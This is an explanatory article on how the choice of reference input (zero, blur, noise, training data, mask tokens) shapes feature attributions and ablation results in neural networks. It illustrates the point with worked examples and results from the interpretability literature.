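# Choosing the reference point when comparing a model with a degraded version of itself

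## What does it mean to compare a model with a degraded version of itself?

Comparing a neural network with a degraded version of itself is a standard technique in machine-learning research. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does well on example data. People can learn almost nothing by looking at the weights directly, so researchers run the network twice, once intact and once with something missing, and study what changed. The missing thing can be a patch of a photograph, a signal inside the network, its last few layers, or the later part of its training.

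Call the intact network, running on its intact input, the full model, and the damaged run the reference. (Papers on explaining predictions usually call it the "baseline".) Most methods of this kind rest on one subtraction:

$$\Delta = m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{reference})$$

*m* is the quantity the researcher chooses to measure, such as the probability of the label "dog" for a photograph or accuracy on a test. If Δ is large, researchers usually conclude that whatever the reference lacks was important. When *m* counts errors, they reverse the subtraction.

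Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 published explanation methods share this remove-and-compare form. The methods differ in how they remove a feature of the input, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they combine the results of many removals into one score per feature. The same subtraction is also used outside explanation methods. Contrastive decoding chooses words by subtracting a weaker model's scores from the full model's, and model diffing uses the subtraction to find what a round of training changed. In all of these, changing the reference can change Δ as much as changing the model.

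### Layers, activations and logits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then rewrites that list step by step, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The numbers at one layer and one token position are an activation. (Some authors use the word for a single number in the list.)

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that lets non-experts edit a model's activations. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's next token is *Rome*. If the user copies in an activation from the same layer at the word "Tower" in a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the next token becomes *Paris*. Researchers call this activation patching.

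After the last layer, the model has one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. With only two candidates, logits of 5 and 3 give probabilities of about 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 105 and 103. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out that only the differences between logits are meaningful. This matters for the choice of *m*. If the logit for *Rome* is four points lower in the reference, the model could have lost confidence in *Rome*, or every logit could have dropped by four and left the prediction unchanged, so the gap between the logits for *Rome* and *Paris* is safer to measure.

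### Four places to do the damage

The most familiar way to degrade a model is to remove part of its input. For example, a researcher might cover the dog in a photograph with a grey square, run the classifier again, and measure how far the score for "dog" falls. But the grey square is still image content. Much of the mathematics behind these methods comes from game theory, where a player is either in the game or out of it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) notes that a neural network has no such clear notion of absence. Every pixel must have some value, so the researcher has to choose which value counts as "missing".

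Researchers can also leave the input unchanged and damage the network itself, much as an electrician flips one breaker to find out which lamps go dark. In this method, called ablation, the researcher overwrites one activation with a value that carries no information about the input, such as zero or an average, and lets the remaining layers run as usual.

A model can also be degraded by reducing its depth. An early exit applies the final scoring step to an intermediate layer, which gives the model's prediction "assuming nothing more is added", as *What do your logits know?* (2026) puts it. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite the token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model goes on to use may not appear as a top-ranked token at all. Layer pruning also reduces depth, but it skips some middle layers and keeps the last ones.

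Finally, the reference can have different weights, most naturally those of the same model earlier in training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) transplants parts of the mature model into a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the low point of a temporary dip in performance. Transplanting one attention head, a small unit that moves information between token positions, closes 67.9% of the gap between the two models. Adding eight more components brings the figure to 88.1%. These percentages are shares of the gap for this checkpoint, and a different early checkpoint would have given a different gap.

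### One model, two rankings

A model with two inputs is enough to show how much hangs on the reference. Let

$$f(a, b) = 2a + b$$

and take the input a = 1, b = 3, so that f = 5. Which input matters more?

With (0, 0) as the reference, the output there is 0 and the difference to explain is 5. Moving *a* from 0 to 1 adds 2, and moving *b* from 0 to 3 adds 3, so *b* matters more. If the reference is (0, 2.5) instead, the output there is 2.5 and the difference to explain is also 2.5. The input *a* still contributes 2, but *b* moves only from 2.5 to 3 and contributes 0.5, so *a* now matters four times as much as *b*.

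| Reference (a, b) | Output at reference | Difference | Contribution of a | Contribution of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Both rows are correct. In a linear model like this one, each contribution is the input's coefficient times its distance from the reference, and the contributions always add up to the difference in output. If *a* stays at 0 in the reference, the ranking flips as soon as the reference value for *b* passes 1. At 3, *b* gets no credit, although the model depends on it as much as before. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that an "important" variable may simply be the one furthest from the chosen reference, so nobody can interpret an attribution (a set of such scores) without knowing the reference.

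Averaging over many references does not remove the need to choose them. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) consider a model that recommends a job applicant to a moving company only if the applicant is both male and a good lifter, a rule that treats the two features identically. To explain why the model recommends a male good lifter, they draw the missing features from a pool of reference applicants and average each feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can be restored.

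In the actual applicant pool, 90% are male, half are good lifters, and every good lifter is male. The average recommendation score is 0.5. Restoring "male" first leaves it at 0.5, while restoring "good lifter" first raises it to 0.9. The final credit is 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting. If the pool instead contains every combination equally often, each feature gets 0.375. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would get quite different impressions from these two results, even though the hiring rule is the same.

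Something similar happens in real language models. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that in LLaMA2-7B, up to four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in the hidden state for a short sentence are enormous, the largest about 10,000 times the median. When they set these few numbers to zero, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 5.47 to infinity. Average accuracy on five reasoning and question-answering tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Judged against a reference of zero, these are about the most important numbers in the model. But when Sun and colleagues set them to their average values instead, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%. The model depends on these numbers as a kind of constant, but they hardly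 vary from one text to the next, so they carry almost no information about the text.

The size of the effect also depends on the model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Replacing the massive activations with zeros raised LLaMA-3.2-3B's perplexity from 7.26 to about 18,441, while replacing them with their averages left it at 7.26. In Falcon-2-11B, even zeros raised perplexity only from 4.91 to 5.28.

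### What a difference can mix together

Suppose a researcher replaces the word "Poland" in a question about its capital with random characters, and the score for *Warsaw* drops. The score may have dropped because the model lost the information it needed, because the new string is unlike anything in its training data, or because the damage impaired something more general, such as recognising that the text is a question. Any Δ can combine loss of the information under study, disturbance from an unfamiliar state, and loss of unrelated competence.

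Usually only the lost information is of interest, and it can be a small part of the total. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, warned early on that scores may drop after pixel changes simply because the network has never seen such images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, put numbers on the worry. They overwrote a random 90% of the pixels in a large set of photographs. An image classifier with 76.68% accuracy on clean pictures fell to 0.5%. When they trained new networks from scratch on the damaged pictures, accuracy came back to 63.53%. Most of what a classifier needs was evidently still in the remaining tenth of the pixels, and the original network could not use it in that form. (The retrained networks are different networks, which may lean on cues the original ignored,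 so the split between 13 points of lost information and 63 of disturbance is only rough.)

The proportions look similar inside a language model. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes "deletion", where the replacement value removes information, from "spoofing", where it gives later layers false information or puts them in a state that never occurred in training. Replacing a component's output with any constant removes all its information about the input, so if one constant does more harm than another, the extra harm cannot come from missing information. Li and Janson therefore searched for the least harmful constant. On a task of completing sentences with the right name, the damage it caused for the median component of GPT-2-small was 11.1% of the damage caused by zeros. At least 89% of the effect of zero ablation is therefore spoofing, and possibly more,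 since even the best constant may cause some spoofing.

Loss of unrelated competence is harder to notice, because the measurement may look sensible. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed a handful of individual weights in OLMo-1B. Accuracy on multiple-choice school science questions dropped from 60.65% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Perplexity on ordinary text rose 3,663-fold, so the model had lost language ability in general, but someone who saw only the science scores might conclude that those weights stored its science knowledge. In the larger OLMo-7B, perplexity rose even more, 4,400-fold, yet accuracy on the same questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, because a badly damaged model can still often pick the least bad of four fixed answers.

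That experiment mixes disturbance with lost competence, because removing the weights also gives later layers unfamiliar inputs. An early training checkpoint separates the two better because it runs as training left it, but it may be worse at grammar as well as at the skill under study. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang (2026) raises the same concern about contrastive decoding, where the deliberately weakened model may have lost ordinary language ability along with the unwanted bias.

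The choice of reference can reduce this part of the mixture. Replacing activations with an average over inputs of the same kind, or with activations from another such input, removes what varies across those inputs and keeps what they share. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), this lets a researcher isolate a narrow language task while leaving generic grammar processing intact.

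A small Δ also needs careful interpretation, because if the same information is available in two places, removing one copy may change nothing. Hooker and colleagues saw this with redundant features in artificial data.

### Why compare at all

The slope of the output at the actual input can be zero even when the input matters, so measuring importance by slope, without choosing a reference, is not a reliable way to avoid these problems. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so *x* gets no credit, although the output would have been 0 if *x* had been 0. A slope is also itself a comparison, with an input only slightly different from the actual one. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for using references because blaming a cause already involves imagining its absence.

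Everyday explanations also involve a comparison. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), drawing on research in philosophy and psychology, argues that people explain why one thing happened *rather than* another, even when they leave the alternative unspoken. For example, the answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" depends on the alternative. If the alternative is leaving the door closed, the answer may be that the room was hot. If it is opening the window, the window may have been stuck. If it is Michael opening the door, Elizabeth may have been sitting closer.

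Calling a fact "known" requires a comparison, just as calling something "important" does. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures a language model's knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one and counting how often the correct answer scores higher. With three correct and four incorrect answers there are twelve pairs, and a model that ranks nine of them correctly scores 0.75. This method compares answers within one intact model. How much higher *Warsaw* scores in the full model than in a degraded run is a different quantity, and it can be large even when the full model still ranks *Kraków* above *Warsaw*.

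## What should stand in for a missing input?

Sundararajan and colleagues' integrated gradients method adds up the slopes along the path from a reference to the input, because a flat slope at the input itself can be misleading. The method also makes it easy to see how an attribution depends on the reference.

### Integrated gradients

Let *F* be the network's output, *x* the input and *x′* the reference. Draw a straight line between the two:

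$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha\,(x - x'), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The network receives the reference at α = 0 and the input at α = 1. If the input *x* is a photograph and the reference *x′* is a black image, α = 0.3 gives the photograph at 30% of its brightness.

As α grows, each feature *i* (a pixel, for example) moves from its reference value to its actual value at the constant rate *xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

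$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}$$

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes the total change, *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*). The right side has one term per feature, and that term is the feature's attribution:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions therefore sum to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), a property called completeness. Their one-variable network levels off at *x* = 1. With an input of 2 and a reference of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives *x* an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

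In practice, a computer averages the slopes at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total against that difference every time.

That check tests only the arithmetic. Completeness holds for any reference, so attributions that add up exactly are not evidence that the reference was sensible.

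A second family of methods divides up the same difference in jumps. Start from the reference, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and credit each feature with the change in output when it switches. Then average over every possible order. The result is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

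Here *N* is the set of all *n* features, and *v*(*S*) is the output when the features in *S* have their actual values and something else fills in the rest. Merrick and Taly made this kind of calculation for the moving company.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree even with the same reference. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, the first number is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley value gives each number ½, because it averages over both orders of switching the numbers from reference to input, and the output rises only at the second switch. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". They prefer integrated gradients for deep networks partly because it takes less computation. For an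 image of 100 by 100 pixels, the Shapley value needs 10,000 runs of the network for a single ordering. They also suspect that images mixing real and reference pixels may be very different from anything in the training data.

Dimmed photographs have a similar problem. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots an image classifier's score for the correct class as a black image is gradually brightened into the original photograph. The score rises sharply while the image is still nearly black, then levels off, so most of the attribution comes from how the network responds to very dark pictures.

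### Two tests of a reference

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend first checking that the network's score for the reference is near zero. If it is, the attributions sum to roughly the prediction, so a reader can treat them as shares of it.

A near-zero score isn't enough to make an input a good reference, because a tiny, carefully designed change can push the "elephant" score of a microscope photograph to zero. If that photograph were the reference for explaining an elephant prediction, the explanation would partly concern the microscope. The reference should therefore also carry no signal. For pictures, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" suggests a black image and mentions noise as an alternative. Both can have a near-zero score and carry no signal, but they lead to different attributions.

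### Candidates for pictures and tables

Zero is the usual choice, on the assumption that it represents a missing input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical counterexample. Suppose a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and it flags a patient whose level is 0. With a reference of zeros, the difference between the patient's level and the reference, *xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*, is 0, so the explanation attributes none of the alarm to blood sugar, even though such a level would be fatal. The explanation for a healthy patient is little better, because it compares that patient with someone who is dying.

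Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the input and the reference, so with a black reference it gives no credit to the black parts of a killer whale. Any other single-colour reference does the same to pixels of its own colour. This is partly intended, since a value that represents absence should get no credit, but it becomes a problem when the object really is that colour.

The meaning of zero also depends on how the data is encoded. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes that meaning as arbitrary. For example, if gender is coded as 0 or 1, a reference of zero gives the feature no credit in predictions for whichever group is coded 0. Even "black" and "zero" can be different references. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, used handwritten digits with pixel values rescaled to run from −0.42 to 2.82, so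 black was −0.42 and zero was a dark grey.

Replacing a missing feature with its average removes the dependence on how the feature is coded, but it treats the average as neutral, so height and weight get no credit for the prediction when a person is average in both. That may be fine if the question is why this person's prediction differs from an average person's. It is harder to justify for a strongly nonlinear model, where two average values can still have a large joint effect, or for photographs, whose average is a grey blur.

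The maximum-distance reference addresses the blind spot by giving every pixel the valid colour furthest from its actual one, so no pixel can match its reference. But the result resembles a harsh negative of the photograph, with the object's outline still in it, so it fails the no-signal test badly. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) adds that the researcher cannot set the network's output at this reference.

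A blurred copy matches most people's idea of a picture with the information taken out. It favours fine detail, because blurring barely changes a pixel that looks like its neighbours. Such pixels therefore get little credit, while edges get a lot.

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, use blur for the path as well as the endpoint. Their method starts from a picture so blurred that nothing is recognisable and sharpens it step by step, adding up the slopes as before. The mathematical argument for this is that increasing Gaussian blur weakens bright and dark spots and never creates new ones. Fading from noise can create new ones, and Xu and colleagues blame this for false highlights around a starfish in their comparison.

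Xu and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labelled a container "eggnog". Integrated gradients starting from noise highlighted the top of the container, while the blur method highlighted the packaging label. The classifier labelled similar containers without the packaging label "water jug", which suggests the label mattered. The blur method still uses a fixed reference, although Xu and colleagues say it does away with one. The attributions depend on where the path starts, and someone must decide how much blur is enough.

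Noise avoids favouring any one colour. Uniform noise replaces every pixel with a random valid value, but a few replacements land near the true value by chance, and those pixels then get too little credit. Averaging over many draws fixes this. Gaussian noise centred on the actual picture leaves it plainly visible when the noise is weak, so the reference keeps much of the information it is meant to remove. Both kinds of noise also treat pixels as independent, although in real photographs a pixel's value can mostly be predicted from its neighbours.

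Erion and colleagues' expected gradients uses real training examples as references and averages over them:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

*D* is the training data, and α is a random point on the path. The attributions now sum to the difference between this prediction and the average one. This handles the blood-sugar case well, since the method compares the patient at 0 with many patients at ordinary levels. It also changes what "missing" means, because each training photograph is full of signal and the only thing absent is knowledge of which photograph will be drawn. The method converges more slowly, and its intermediate pictures look like double exposures, which the network never saw in training either.

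Tan objects that all these references are uninformative to people, or relative to a dataset, when they ought to be uninformative to the model. A black image tells a classifier of black and white images everything. Tan's alternative is to search for the input at which the network is most undecided:

$$x' = \arg\max_x H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x))\big)$$

*f*(*x*) is the list of logits, and *H* is entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. On small artificial datasets where the relevant features were known, Tan tried every constant value as the reference. The value that gave the most accurate attributions was almost the same as the one that gave the highest entropy.

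The criterion can conflict with the two tests above. With *K* classes, a completely undecided network gives each class a probability of 1/*K*, which is near zero for 1,000 classes but 50% for two. Because the search uses only the output, it could also find a peculiar image that happens to leave the network undecided, like the doctored microscope.

Tan also ran a deletion test, replacing the pixels that each attribution ranked highest and measuring how much the network's confidence fell. A larger drop is better. The replacement values came from the maximum-entropy reference, which biases the test towards that reference.

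| Reference | Fully connected network, digits | Convolutional network, digits | ResNet18, colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Black | 0.250 | 0.504 | 0.381 |
| White | 0.188 | 0.446 | 0.396 |
| Maximum distance | 0.131 | 0.382 | 0.379 |
| Training average | 0.274 | 0.503 | 0.382 |
| Blur | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| Uniform noise | 0.210 | 0.471 | 0.447 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
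| Maximum entropy, one value for all pixels | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Maximum entropy, any pixel values | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |
| *Random attribution, for comparison* | *0.010* | *0.160* | *0.322* |

Even with that advantage, maximum entropy is clearly best only on the first network. Gaussian noise is slightly ahead on the third, where zero, black and blur barely beat a random attribution. Maximum distance is last or tied for last among the real references on every network. The rest of the ranking depends on the network, and these results don't support a general recommendation.

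### True to the model or true to the data

With tables of data, a sharper disagreement has grown up around features that go together. Suppose the software keeps a person's age at 15 and fills in the missing features from someone else's record. The result may be what *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) calls a teenage grandmother. The alternative is to fill in only values that are plausible for a 15-year-old. In symbols:

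$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

*x_S* stands for the features the software keeps, and *X* with the barred subscript for the ones it fills in. (Many papers call the marginal version "interventional". *Rational Shapley Values* and *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) use that word for a third option, which follows cause and effect among the features in the real world.)

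*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for the marginal version with a small example. The model is *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁, which does not depend on *x*₂. In the data, the two features are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is ½, which leaves a difference of ½ to explain.

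Under marginal filling, *x*₁ gets all the credit. Under conditional filling, knowing that *x*₂ = 1 implies that *x*₁ = 1, so either feature alone raises the expected output from ½ to 1, and each gets ¼. The table also includes a second model, *g*, that uses only *x*₂.

| Model | Marginal credit (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Conditional credit (*x*₁, *x*₂) |
|---|---|---|
| *f* = *x*₁ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| *g* = *x*₂ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

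Janzing and colleagues consider the top right cell decisive because a feature the program ignores receives half the credit there. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. The characteristics may be impossible to separate, but anyone can change one number without changing the others. Since the numbers cause the output, they argue, a researcher testing the effect of one number should set it and let the others vary as they normally would.

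Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same thing in a real model. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression. It ignored seven of its ten features, but conditional filling gave credit to all seven.

Sundararajan and Najmi also found a practical weakness in conditioning. If a patient's exact blood pressure occurs nowhere else in the data, conditioning on it leaves only that patient. When every feature's value is unique in this way, the first feature in the ordering gets all the credit, so averaging over orderings gives every feature the same share, whatever the model does. They point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. Smoothing helps, but the attributions then depend on how much smoothing the researcher chooses.

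The argument against marginal filling starts from the other column. The models *f* and *g* give identical predictions on every record that can occur, yet marginal filling produces opposite explanations for them. Suppose *x*₁ is sex and *x*₂ is a perfect proxy for it. A company could switch from *f* to *g*, decide every case as before, and show an auditor that sex now gets zero credit.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) carried out a version of this trick in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. With marginal filling, the credit for sex fell to zero, while conditional filling gave similar explanations for the two networks.

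Their second argument is that a network's output on impossible records may be meaningless. They tested this on artificial data with 20 features that normally agree, apart from noise. In the 1% of records that were outliers, the first five features disagreed with the other fifteen, so the right explanation was known in advance. A detector found the outliers with perfect accuracy, but marginal attributions failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases with minimal noise and in two-thirds with the most noise. Conditional attributions failed far less often. Marginal attributions fail because mixing two normal records can produce an outlier, and the detector responds to it.

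A defender of marginal filling could reply that the second network in the census example may really have stopped using the sex field. Changing that field would then not change its decisions, and the remaining discrimination would come through other features. Knowing that the network doesn't use the field is useful, but an auditor also needs to know that its decisions still correlate with sex.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. For rejected loan applicants, they trained a model to predict default and let each hypothetical applicant set up to ten features to their average values, in the order an attribution suggested. Marginal attributions lowered the predicted risk much further. (This was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal credit is exactly how far the score moves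 when the applicant makes that change.)

Chen and colleagues' second case favours conditional attributions. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of the genes, chosen at random. Then they trained a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 because they spread credit to genes the model had dropped. In this case, it doesn't matter which of several equally good genes the model kept. They also found that a less sparse model spread the credit by itself, so part of the remedy may be to train a different model.

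The disagreement continues in applied work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts Janzing and colleagues with Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer conditional filling for risk management because marginal filling can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both methods. Conditional filling, for example, needs a second model of how the features are related, and errors in that model end up in the explanation. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting the credit into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between features.

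Claims about a model's inner workings need the marginal version, because conditional credit alone cannot show that a model uses a feature. But a marginal attribution is only as reliable as the model's behaviour on records that do not exist, and the outlier experiment shows how bad that behaviour can be.

### What a missing word looks like

A missing input is even harder to represent in text than in images. In a language model, integrated gradients runs from a reference embedding to the real one (an embedding is a token's list of numbers before the first layer), but text has no natural equivalent of a black image to use as the reference.

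For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros. They acknowledge that it corresponds to no valid text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so an embedding of zero represents a complete lack of importance. Unlike the zero embedding, a padding token, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long, is part of the vocabulary. So is the mask token in models such as RoBERTa, which learn by filling in masked words.

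Deleting the word can change what the sentence means, even though deletion seems closest to true absence. Removing "not" from "they are not lazy" leaves "they are lazy", a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, so the model receives false information as well as less information. Deletion also shifts the position of every later word. It leaves no embedding for integrated gradients to start from, so it suits only methods that remove a word and compare outputs.

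In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared four of these references in a RoBERTa model that rates how goal-directed a text sounds. They used about 4,700 tweets and sentences, with 300 points on each path. They scored each reference by measuring how far the rating moved when they removed the words with the highest attributions, and again when they kept only those words.

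Zero, padding and the average embedding performed about equally well. The mask token was slightly but consistently worse, and the difference was statistically significant. Aghababaei and colleagues chose zero because it also gave the output closest to zero for most text lengths. The mask token's result is surprising, since RoBERTa was trained to predict masked tokens. The mask token may do worse because training masks only about 15% of the tokens in a text, so a sentence made entirely of masks is still unlike anything in the training data.

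*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask embedding as the reference for a model whose training often replaced words with masks. It points out that autoregressive models, which predict text one token at a time, have no trained reference of this sort. For them, zeros and padding are both out-of-distribution. Even a trained mask is only a partial solution, because integrated gradients also uses points between the mask embedding and the real word's embedding, and those points don't match any token.

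For autoregressive models, which include most large language models, researchers mostly use whatever reference is at hand. *Noiser* (2025) compares attribution methods and uses all-zero embeddings as the reference for integrated gradients. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the software's default reference for integrated gradients, and for a related method it replaces every token with token 0 in the vocabulary. That token varies by model, and in GPT-2 it is an exclamation mark.

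The blind spot for values that match the reference also occurs inside these networks. *LIG* (2026) traces how tokens influence one another within a layer, and one of its options uses a token's own vector as the reference. The token's influence on itself then comes out as exactly zero because, as with the killer whale's black skin, the input matches the reference. The method has to estimate that influence using a zero reference instead.

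In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test of integrated gradients on autoregressive models. They tested six models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families, with roughly 1 to 4 billion weights each, on predicting the last word of a passage and translating German into English. For each method, they zeroed the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with the highest attributions and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell.

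Input times gradient, one of the rival methods, multiplies each embedding by the slope at the actual input. Integrated gradients from zero multiplies the same embedding by the average slope on the way from zero, so the two differ only in whether they use the path. Using the path made the result clearly worse in six of the twelve combinations of model and task. In Gemma-3 1B on the last-word task, for example, the drop shrank from 1.56 to 0.69. In five combinations, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other. Integrated gradients was clearly better only for Gemma-3 4B on translation, where its drop was 1.34 against 1.17, the best result of any method there.

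The test replaces tokens with zeros, which should favor a method that starts from zero, so the method's losses are more telling. The most likely explanation is that slopes at half-faded embeddings are a poor guide to how the model treats real words. However, Liu and colleagues used only 20 points per path, and too coarse an average could account for some of the gap. *GrAInS* (2025) provides contrary evidence from a different use, steering the output of language models and vision-language models with attributions. It found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried, with references such as masked or zero embeddings.

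## Can a deletion test show which reference input is right?

Judging references by whether their attributions highlight the object in the picture can give the wrong answer. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives an example in which a network learned to recognise handwritten digits from images where the brightness of the top left corner revealed the digit. The network came to rely heavily on that corner, and expected gradients correctly highlighted it. An edge detector, which uses no information about the network, traced the digit instead, and to a person that looks like the better explanation.

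*RISE* (2018) proposed two tests that measure the network's output instead of asking people. The deletion test, which Tan also used, replaces pixels a few at a time, highest attribution first, and reruns the network after each step. If the prediction depends on those pixels, the probability of the original class should fall quickly, so a small area under the probability curve is a good score. The insertion test starts with every pixel replaced and restores the highest-ranked ones first. The probability should then rise quickly, so a large area is a good score.

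Both tests replace the removed pixels with a filler, usually zero for deletion and a blurred copy for insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) still follows this convention. But zero and blur are also candidate references, so we have to choose a reference before we can run the test that is supposed to show which one is right.

### Each reference wins its own test

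The model *f*(*a*, *b*) = 2*a* + *b* with input (1, 3) shows the problem. There are two possible orders of deletion. The table gives the output for each order before any deletion, after one and after both.

| Filler (a, b) | Delete a first | Delete b first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5, 3, 0 | 5, 2, 0 | b first |
| (0, 2.5) | 5, 3, 2.5 | 5, 4.5, 2.5 | a first |

With (0, 0) as the reference, *b* had the larger attribution, so *b* would be deleted first. With (0, 2.5), *a* had the larger attribution and would be deleted first. Whichever of the two references the test uses as the filler therefore scores better.

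The same thing happens in every linear model. If feature *i* has coefficient *wᵢ* and the filler sets it to *rᵢ*, deleting it lowers the output by

$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

The best deletion order starts with the feature for which this quantity is largest. The same quantity is the feature's attribution when *r* is the reference, so no other reference can do better on the test than the one that matches the filler.

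The bias also appears in deep networks, although they are not linear and a reference that matches the filler will not always score best. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared references on 1,000 correctly classified photographs, using either the average colour or blur as the filler. References drawn from the training images or from uniform noise did better than most. The blur reference did as well as these when the filler was also blur. Noise was not used as a filler, so the noise reference never had the same advantage.

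The article also reports a test that deletes a whole box around the attribution's centre of mass, because a single deleted pixel is easy to guess from its neighbours. All the references then scored about the same, and only slightly better than a random map, probably because photographers put the object in the middle.

Language models have the same problem. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that the attribution method Value Zeroing zeroes features and measures the effect on the prediction. A deletion test that also measures changes in probability should in theory give this method the best possible score. Counting how often the predicted class flips may weaken the advantage, but the method and the test still both zero features.

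### How far the rankings move

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested how much the filler matters. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, with over 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, then changed the filler and scored the methods again. Across their experiments they used 11 fillers: zero, the average and median colours of the dataset, the average colour of the image, a random colour, two kinds of noise, pixels shuffled locally or across the whole image, and two ways of scrambling the image's frequencies.

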